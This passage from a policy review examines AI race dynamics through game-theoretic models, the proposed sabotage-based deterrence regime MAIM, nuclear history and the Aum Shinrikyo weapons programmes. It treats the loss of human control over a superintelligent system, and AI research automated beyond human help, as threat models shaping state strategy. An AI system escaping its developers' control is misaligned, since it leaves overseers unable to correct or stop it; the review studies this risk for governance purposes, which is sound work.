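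They find that safety research can backfire through risk compensation, as when drivers with better brakes go faster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each have a powerful system with a 40% chance of causing a disaster and a weaker one with a 5% chance, and that both use the weaker one. Researchers then halve the powerful system's risk to 20%. If this tempts the states to switch, the risk they face rises from 5% to 20%. This effect arises only while competitors are holding back their riskiest technology, because once they are using it, making it safer lowers the risk.

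Anthropic's handling of Mythos was similar in that better safeguards led to wider use, but we cannot tell from this alone whether total risk rose or fell.

Stafford and colleagues also qualify the idea that a close race is the most dangerous kind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back until it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a technology it does not yet understand and becomes more careful as it catches up. Export controls on chips might therefore reduce the risk if they left China too far behind to gamble, but increase it if they left China hostile and just close enough to try.

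Faster safety research may not end a race either. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow their work on capabilities so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines this idea with a model of two companies that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to full speed. Whenever the more advanced company's capability gets ahead of safety, both companies face a chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In one version of the model, both companies racing at full speed is still an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

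### Whether holding back can be in a state's interest

People who think a race is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, although both would prefer that neither did. A RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, considers how the United States and China could fall into this trap. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work.)

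Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that superintelligence creates a different game. They start from the assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, they reason, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Losing control of a system that could defeat any army would also be a catastrophe for its maker. Even if the system stayed under control, they argue, it would give a few people overwhelming power over their own country, threatening the democracy it was meant to defend.

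Secrecy does not solve the problem, because rivals who can steal the research keep pace with the project, and those who cannot have more reason to attack it.

Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman expect each state to prefer mutual restraint to winning a race. They call the result a trust dilemma and illustrate it with payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state should therefore do what it expects its rival to do. With these payoffs, holding back has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than one in nine.

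This conclusion depends heavily on the payoff for racing alone. Raising it from 2 to 11 turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who thinks a lone winner could probably control a superintelligence, and would gain enormously from it, will choose the higher payoff.

Katzke and Futerman do not claim that fear of extinction is enough to stop a state from building a dangerous AI system. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If a Chinese system would be as bad as a loss of control, the United States builds its own. It would have a reason to stop only if inspections or an agreement lowered the chance of China building a system to below 10%.

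In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the AGI race. They argue that the gains from winning may be smaller than advocates suppose and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate when a state would do better to pause than to race. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its system. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from losing control. W measures how much better it is to win than to lose, up to 1 if the winner takes everything. The greater the uncertainty, σ (sigma), the less a state gains in the race by skipping precautions.

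For two evenly matched states, their formulas give the following thresholds for C:

| Assumptions | A state pauses if its rival pauses | A state pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

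Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the two, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause, as in *The Manhattan Trap*. In the top row, the states would be between the thresholds if a catastrophe were twice as bad as a safe win is good.

When one state is ahead, a fourth outcome becomes possible, in which the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance. This happens with C at 2, a lead of 0.2 and the assumptions of the top row.

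*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to a state's choice between waiting and deploying. It argues that the danger threatens every state equally whichever option a given state chooses, so it cancels out when that state compares the two. Nuclear retaliation does not cancel out, because a state can avoid it by not attacking.

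The two papers disagree about whether one state's restraint makes the world safer. In one, waiting achieves little if a rival would soon deploy an equally dangerous system, however terrible the outcome. Roussel and colleagues find that waiting helps, because they assume that a state that pauses cannot cause a catastrophe. This assumption is generous, since in their model one state still ends up with a superintelligence if both pause, and it is perfectly safe.

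The 15% risk is also an assumption, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. At 5%, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 2.9.

They believe that governments are coming to see a loss of control as more harmful, and point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the AI safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the Trump administration has cited the danger of losing ground to competitors as a reason not to regulate. So it isn't clear that official perceptions are moving in one direction.

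Few of these models include misuse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, including misuse and proliferation, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a possible bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The NPT offers a similar bargain over peaceful nuclear energy.

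### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM relies on threats instead of trust. Hendrycks and colleagues present it both as a prediction of how states will behave and as a policy worth strengthening. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three premises, with the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, though the roles could be reversed:

1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (Delaney's estimate is about 70%).
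2. If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months (60%).
3. If that happens, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as a description of events.

Much of the argument over the first premise is about how far ahead one country could get. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written with Delaney, Wildeford doubts that either side could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into an enormous one. Delaney points out that even with such a lead, a superintelligence might fail to disable every nuclear weapon. A few dozen surviving warheads could be enough to protect China.

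On the second premise, China has several options short of war. It could hack a training run or secretly hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables before it considered missile strikes. MAIM's supporters value this escalation ladder because each step gives the other side a warning and time to negotiate. But China might hold back because it feared retaliation or expected to catch up by stealing the model.

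The third premise affects the second, since China has less reason to attack if it expects the United States to fight back. Delaney thinks American voters care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, but accepts that hawks could prevail.

### How closely MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence

Under mutual assured destruction, each side knows that if it launches a nuclear attack, enough of its enemy's weapons will survive to destroy it in return. Each therefore needs to detect an attack, protect some weapons from a first strike, and make clear what would provoke a response. MAIM differs in all of these respects.

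A nuclear strike is hard to miss, though warning systems have given false alarms. AI progress happens inside companies, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe. Those supporters suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of superintelligence, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can credibly make the threat.

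Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology, even when little is at stake. They compare MAIM to American preemptive efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that sabotage can leave the saboteur less able to monitor the programme, since the strikes on Iran led the IAEA to withdraw its inspectors.

Nuclear deterrence requires each side's weapons to be able to survive a first strike, while MAIM requires each side's AI projects to stay exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the data centres for leading models are so large, and give off so much heat, that developers could not easily protect them by putting them underground. They also advise against hardening data centres in ways that would look like a drastic escalation. Delaney suggests that those who want MAIM to work stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity,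 so that rivals can see into each other's projects. This is in tension with preventing misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights secure enough to keep out terrorists, but a project that is open to Chinese spies may also be open to others, and whatever the spies steal could spread further.

The main red line that MAIM's supporters propose as a trigger for attack is a large number of AI systems conducting AI research without human help. MIRI objects that companies could approach this line in small steps, none of which would justify an attack. Companies have already begun to approach it, since AI writes most of the leading developers' code. MIRI also fears that the final stage might happen too fast for anyone to respond.

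Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections for this stage run from months to years, and that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no country has tested the threat. However, everyone would recognise such an attack once it happened, while it would be harder to agree that a company's research had become too automated.

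### Whether sabotage would be enough

A state that could detect a dangerous project might still be unable to stop it. MIRI cites an estimate that Stuxnet damaged only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, sabotage by both sides slowed AI development without halting it. Developers can also save copies of a model during training and return to the last good one.

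Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, they argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. This would be decisive if giving in meant abandoning AI, but under MAIM a state that complies can keep developing AI slowly alongside its rival, so it still has something to lose.

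Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can be useful even when it fails to stop a project, because a state that insists on racing must spend money defending its data centres and reveals its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also argue that bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, but a policy of threatening sabotage gives states more occasions to act on bad intelligence.

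Other strategists draw a different lesson from the Cold War. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. Both differ from MAIM, which needs AI projects to remain easy to disrupt. Resilience seems the better choice if a country can survive coming second in the race. If it can't, efforts to protect an American project might make China feel it had to attack before the protection was complete.

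### Whether AI competition is an arms race

The models above describe a contest to be first, whereas an arms race can continue for decades without a winner. The Manhattan Project, in which American scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb before them, was closer to the contest in *Racing to the Precipice* than the later American and Soviet missile build-up.

An essay in Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line. It contends that a temporary lead brings little reward because new weapons have always spread quickly to countries able to build them, and digital technologies are even easier to copy. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly calls the competition a marathon to spread AI through the economy, in which a country gains more from using AI widely than from inventing the most advanced system a few months before its rivals. These arguments fit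 Hatz's finding that scholars tend to avoid the term "arms race" for AI as a whole.

In the models, a race without a finish line would have a low W or a low e. Losing would matter less, so states could be more careful. But the easy copying that makes second place less frightening for a government also puts dangerous capabilities within reach of more criminals and terrorists. The Lawfare argument therefore weakens the case for racing but gives no reason to think misuse is less likely.

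It would also be much weaker if automated AI research gave the leader an advantage that others could not copy in time. Supporters of the race framing expect this, and nothing in the history of earlier weapons rules it out.

Nobody has measured enmity, the value of winning or the harm from losing control, so a figure such as s = 0.4 is a worked example, not an estimate. Researchers can still test a model's assumptions. One such assumption is about whether a rival would build the same system anyway, which largely determines whether the size of a catastrophe would restrain governments. Better intelligence or inspections could provide evidence on this.

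## What the nuclear record shows

In 1939, physicists who had fled the Nazis assumed that Germany would build an atomic bomb if the United States did not, and urged the American government to act. Germany never came close to a bomb. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) still considers the race reasonable given what the physicists knew, though he notes that signs of the American work slightly sped up the German programme. Writers on AI now use this and later nuclear episodes as evidence about secrecy, rivalry and the spread of dangerous technology, and sometimes draw stronger conclusions than an episode supports.

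### Secrecy before the bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, realised it might make a bomb possible, and spent years trying to keep the idea from Germany. Some people have cited him as proof that one person can foresee a dangerous technology and make it safer. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a case study in which Katja Grace checked that story.

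Grace found that Szilard's predictions were good but that his actions had mixed results. He secretly patented the chain reaction in 1934, but the patent neither kept the idea secret nor interested the military. He had more success persuading colleagues not to publish. But in 1939 the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper on how many neutrons fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can keep going. Grace concludes that this paper led several countries to start weapons programmes.

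Narrower secrets lasted longer. Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered their mistake, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Secrecy may be only part of the explanation. Ord points out that Soviet scientists published an accurate measurement in a prominent journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have made little difference because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

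An idea stays secret only while everyone who has it agrees not to share it, and in 1939 one refusal was enough to end the secrecy. Getting such agreement in AI would be harder, because far more people work on it, and they work for competing companies.

It is also hard to hide the fact that something can be done. Governments hesitated to pay for a bomb that might prove impossible, until the bombing of Hiroshima showed that it worked. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately afterwards. An AI company that announces a new capability gives its rivals similar information, even if it publishes nothing about its methods.

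### What the Soviet spies gained

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, employed about 125,000 people at its peak and had its main laboratory in the desert. Soviet spies still obtained an estimated 10,000 pages of material. In 1943 they learned that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium for a bomb. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave them a detailed description of the Nagasaki design. Ord reports that historians often estimate the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

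Ord concludes from this that AI safety research has to proceed alongside the development of more powerful AI, rather than wait until just before AI reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. He estimates that even with security as tight as the Manhattan Project's, the main ideas would leak within about two months to two years. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for safety work. Ord concedes that the Soviet Union had an unusual advantage in the many communist sympathisers who spied for it out of conviction.

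Theft might save more time with AI than it did with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had the American design in 1945 but did not test a bomb until August 1949, because it still had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium. Stolen model weights would be a finished product. The Soviet case is more like the theft of AI research ideas, since the thief would still need chips to train a model.

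*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how secrecy also harmed the Americans' own planning. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used his control of information to convince President Truman that the American monopoly would last a long time. Two senior science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept such views from being properly considered.

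The same rules limited checks on safety. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it could not, but no outsider could review their work. Review mattered because weapons scientists could make mistakes. In a 1954 test, a hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because scientists had wrongly assumed that one of its ingredients would not react. AI companies that keep their most capable models secret face a similar difficulty, since the people best placed to judge the danger also want the project to succeed.

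### The plan to give up the bomb

In 1946 the United States offered to put its atomic bombs under international control. The first detailed plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, came from a committee that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer advised. The committee thought inspections alone could not stop countries from cheating, so it proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run nuclear power stations. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The plan also relied on "denatured" fuel that would work in a reactor but not in a bomb, which scientists later found to be impossible.

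Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch introduced it as "a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had already made it much less attractive to the Soviet Union. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and threatened violators with swift punishment. It also began with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States would keep its bombs until the last stage. The Soviet Union proposed instead that countries ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, but it insisted on keeping the veto and would have left each country to punish its own violators. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively defeated it.

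Zaidi and Dafoe believe the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin was determined to have a bomb, and many American officials valued their monopoly and expected to stay ahead. Inspection was also a problem because any system open enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to attack.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it surprising that the idea got so far. They conclude that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and the international order is unsettled. They also list reasons AI may be different, including the role of private companies and the possible lack of an event like Hiroshima, which showed everyone what the bomb could do. An international monopoly on advanced AI would therefore face opposition from industry that the 1946 plan did not, and there might be no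 disaster to help overcome it.

They suggest that the two sides could have found a fair exchange more easily if their militaries had been equally strong. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, evenly matched teams are the most dangerous, but that model does not let teams make agreements. If China catches up with the United States in AI, the temptation to cut corners could grow just as a treaty becomes easier to negotiate.

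The years of the American nuclear monopoly are also relevant to MAIM, the proposal to deter rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects. Several American generals and writers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the government's restraint partly to a public tired of war and partly to practical limits. The United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and did not know where many Soviet sites were. Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence could have made an attack a realistic option. Supporters of MAIM want states to see more of each other's AI projects, which could help states verify an agreement but also help them choose targets.

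### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building a dangerous lead in missiles. Figures in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* show that they were wrong. In late 1957, US Air Force intelligence predicted 500 Soviet ICBMs for 1960. By early 1960 the CIA was predicting 36 by the end of the year. The Soviet Union deployed two, and it never had more ICBMs than the United States during the supposed gap.

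British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but estimated the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately because they started from different assumptions. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) maintains that the agency's estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and puts more weight on the impression that Soviet successes in missiles and space made on analysts, politicians and the public. The CIA had an obvious interest in this explanation, but it is plausible. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev made matters worse by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

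John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* notes that as president he received estimates showing the gap was a myth. His administration still went ahead with a large expansion of the nuclear arsenal, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967 Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary since Kennedy's presidency, said the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. The mistake therefore seems to have caused part of the build-up, which continued even after the mistake was corrected. The Soviet Union expanded its own forces, and by about 1970 it had more ICBMs than the United States.

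The German case is good evidence that a false belief about a rival can speed up an arms race. It does little to show that the AI race is imaginary, because American officials also underestimated a rival. One of their war plans assumed that the American atomic monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Satellite photographs did much to settle the argument about missiles. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show how capable the models there are, so a mistaken belief about a rival's AI might last longer.

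### Kennedy's warnings and the slow spread of the bomb

Kennedy also made two of the best-known predictions about nuclear proliferation. In a 1960 election debate, he said there were indications that 10, 15 or 20 countries would have "a nuclear capacity" by 1964 (quoted in Carnegie Endowment, 2003). In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he warned that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, and that a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25.

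| Date of prediction | Year predicted | Predicted number of nuclear powers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1960 | 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| March 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |

The last two rows include Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and the last also includes India, which described its 1974 test as peaceful. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

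Kennedy's 1963 warning was conditional, not simply a failed forecast. He was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests, and said he feared this outcome "unless we are successful". The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a partial ban that August, and the NPT followed in 1968. Such warnings may have helped to produce these agreements, and so to prevent the spread they predicted. His 1960 prediction was about capacity, and many more than nine countries have had the industry and scientists to build a bomb, though most of them chose not to.

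The slow spread has several explanations, which have different implications for AI. One is that controls on fissile material made a bomb slow and expensive to build. Libya tried for decades and failed, despite its oil wealth. But North Korea, a much poorer country, succeeded, so controls could not stop every determined government.

American alliances gave some countries less reason to want a bomb. West Germany and Japan could rely on American nuclear protection, and the United States used its influence to make South Korea and Taiwan abandon weapons programmes.

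The NPT probably helped by giving countries some assurance that their neighbours would not build bombs either. Its effect is hard to measure, because countries that had no plans for a bomb had the least to lose by joining. According to Hatz's review, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only after the United States and the Soviet Union were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading further.

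Many governments decided that they did not need nuclear weapons. Sweden, for example, ended its programme after concluding that the money would be better spent on conventional forces.

These influences overlapped. West Germany had an American security guarantee, signed the NPT and accepted inspections, so its restraint cannot show which mattered most. If controls on nuclear material were the main reason so few countries built the bomb, the record is encouraging for controls on AI chips, at least against states that want to train leading models. If most countries simply did not want the bomb, the record is much less encouraging, because nearly every country wants AI for ordinary economic reasons. Alliances and treaties can influence governments, but they would do little to restrain criminals who have downloaded a model.

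### The Khan network

In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, a European uranium-enrichment firm. He took centrifuge designs and information about suppliers back to Pakistan, where he helped build the enrichment programme behind its bomb. From the late 1980s, Khan and his business partners in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Western intelligence agencies knew something about his activities for years before governments shut the network down. In October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which renounced its weapons programme two months later. Khan confessed on television in early 2004.

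The network got around controls that focused on governments and complete facilities. An insider at a commercial company supplied the original designs, and ordinary engineering firms made many of the parts, some without knowing what they were for. AI companies face similar threats from employees who could steal model weights and from dealers who smuggle chips.

But buying the technology did not guarantee a bomb. Libya received plans for a warhead but never got enough centrifuges working to enrich the uranium it needed. Investigators also found digital copies of weapon designs on network members' computers, and, as with leaked model weights, nobody could be sure of having found every copy.

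### Why terrorists have not built a nuclear bomb

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb, although at least two have shown interest. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo sarin attack, looked for uranium in Australia and tried to obtain a weapon from Russia. Al-Qaeda tried to buy uranium in the 1990s.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb has been getting the material. Ord considers the Hiroshima bomb easy to design compared with the other stages of the programme, but producing its uranium took an enormous industrial effort. A terrorist group would therefore have to steal or buy the uranium. Some of the largest known seizures of stolen highly enriched uranium, in 1994, were about 3 kilograms each, compared with the IAEA's threshold of 25 kilograms. Governments with nuclear weapons also have a strong reason not to give one to terrorists, because investigators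 might trace it and the victim might retaliate.

We can infer little from this success about what would happen without the material barrier. Only a few groups have seriously tried, and the interest of Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda suggests that something other than moral restraint stopped them. No single barrier is as effective against all types of AI misuse. Criminals using AI to break into a computer network, for example, might need only a model, a computer and an internet connection.

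### How researchers use nuclear history

To collect the 43 works in her review, Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint archive, the web and the reference lists of the works she selected. She included English-language works that focused on AI risk or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear history, strategy or institutions. She groups them by the problem they address:

- how a new technology emerges and how governments first try to control it
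- international security and strategy
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a country

Hatz finds that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can be useful even if the two are not very similar. The comparison can provide concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It can provide warnings, including that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would not work for AI. It can also make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. For example, Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Acheson-Lilienthal Report when they propose that an international body control powerful new technologies.

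This is a good answer to critics who think a list of differences makes the comparison worthless. But Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, and works that made no recommendations for AI. These choices suited a review of policy lessons, but they favoured authors who had found something useful in nuclear history, so the 43 works are not a survey of expert opinion on whether the comparison is sound.

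A useful idea can also come from an analogy that is a poor guide to risk. The success of nuclear deterrence doesn't show whether MAIM will work, because the two depend on different conditions. The works on domestic regulation, which Hatz finds quite optimistic, draw partly on the safety of nuclear power stations. Their proposals, such as compulsory incident reports and rules on who pays for damage, are better suited to accidents than to deliberate attacks.

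### What a single precedent can support

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early attempt to control the bomb is in some ways a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. They mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

The wartime race to build the bomb offers a little more evidence. Ord calls it something of a natural experiment because all five major powers attempted it, and their different mistakes show which steps were hard. But the five attempts were not independent, because Britain and the United States shared their research, the Soviet Union stole much of it, and all five countries were at war.

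Another difficulty is that we are studying a world that avoided nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 77 years since a second country acquired one. The chance of such a record would have been 46% if the risk had been 1% a year, and 93% if it had been 0.1%. The record favours the lower figure by only about two to one, so it is weak evidence that deterrence is safe.

The nuclear record is weaker evidence still about the worst outcomes. Historians could have recorded a small nuclear war, so its absence is some evidence about the risk. A war that killed everyone would leave no historians to record it, so every generation that studies the question will find that humanity has survived, however high the risk was. The same would be true of an AI catastrophe that left no survivors.

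Writers can also choose the episode that suits their argument. Someone who opposes an AI race can cite the missile gap, while someone who wants to go faster can cite the 1949 Soviet test, which surprised the Americans. The slow spread of the bomb seems to support the case for nonproliferation, but the Khan network seems to show that nonproliferation controls can be evaded.

Writers have drawn different lessons from the failure of the Baruch Plan. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that negotiators should make it politically easier for countries to give up some sovereignty. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will reject a plan that locks in one country's lead. All three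 lessons are reasonable, but the failure of one plan does not show which would help most with AI.

Zaidi and Dafoe recommend focusing less on how the episode ended than on how people made decisions during it. This is sound advice, because researchers can check whether the same pressures exist today. In 1946 inspectors could not have reassured the Americans without exposing Soviet sites to attack. Engineers can test whether AI inspections would face a similar conflict by finding out whether a chip could report how much computing it has done without revealing its owner's work.

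## What biological weapons, chemical weapons and encryption show

Governments have tried to control biological weapons, chemical weapons and encryption, which may be better precedents for AI misuse than nuclear weapons. Biologists can grow pathogens in laboratories that look like any other, and anyone can copy encryption software as easily as a file of model weights. A fair comparison has to examine who wanted each capability, what stood in their way, what restrictions achieved and what drawbacks they had.

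### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo began in the 1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first predicted that his followers would avert an apocalypse, and later that only they would survive it. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars running for parliament and won almost no votes. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, this defeat seems to have persuaded Asahara to bring about the apocalypse himself.

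Few terrorist groups have had resources comparable to the cult's. The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) puts its membership at 40,000 to 60,000 worldwide and its assets at more than $1 billion, and describes how it recruited scientists to develop weapons. But only a small part of these resources went into the weapons. Bleek puts the spending on them in the millions, and only about a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out the crimes. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral research on viruses but lacked practical experience with bacteria, which the programme relied on.

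Between 1990 and 1993 the cult repeatedly released what it hoped were biological weapons, near targets that included the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves. Bleek thinks the cult probably never obtained a dangerous strain, and that if it had, it would have failed at a later stage. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

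The cult had more success with chemical weapons. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people, according to the Japanese Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000, according to Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. Early counts put the death toll at 13.

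Since the same cult tried both kinds of weapon, differences in money or motive can't easily explain why only one worked. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues investigated both programmes with help from key insiders for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012). When Danzig presented the first edition, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Even the chemical programme fell short of the cult's hopes. Peter Bergen, writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in 2010, considered the subway death toll small for an attack on crowded, enclosed trains by a group with so much money and scientific talent.

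Restrictions seem to have helped a little. Bleek believes the cult avoided legitimate suppliers of bacteria because it feared investigators could trace an order, so it had to rely on less dependable sources. The police disrupted the programme once by accident, when arrests over a fraudulent land purchase frightened the cult into dismantling its weapons facilities. But they also missed a chance to stop it in 1993, when officers took samples after neighbours complained about a foul smell from a cult building. Nobody tested the samples until after the subway attack.

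### Would AI have made the difference?

The cult's failure with biological weapons supports opposite predictions about AI, depending on why it failed. If the main obstacle was skill that people can acquire only in a laboratory, a chatbot would not have helped much. If the cult mainly lacked good advice, AI might have supplied it.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to put into words. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) uses Collins's classification, which divides it into three types. Weak tacit knowledge is what an expert could explain but hasn't written down. Somatic knowledge is in the body, like the ability to ride a bicycle. Communal knowledge belongs to a team, and no single member has all of it.

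Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that all these types matter and that AI can supply only a small part of them. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where a plant in Kazakhstan received samples and full instructions for making an anthrax weapon but took five years to produce it. The staff needed the original designers to work beside them, and then three more years of experiments to adapt the process to local conditions. She adds that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new biological technology would put weapons within reach of amateurs. A novice who relies on AI also lacks the training needed to tell when its advice is wrong.

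The Soviet example is strong evidence that instructions alone were not enough for a professional staff. It is less informative about terrorists, who might settle for something much cruder than a weapon built to military standards. The plant's staff also had only documents until the designers arrived, whereas an AI model can answer questions as problems arise.

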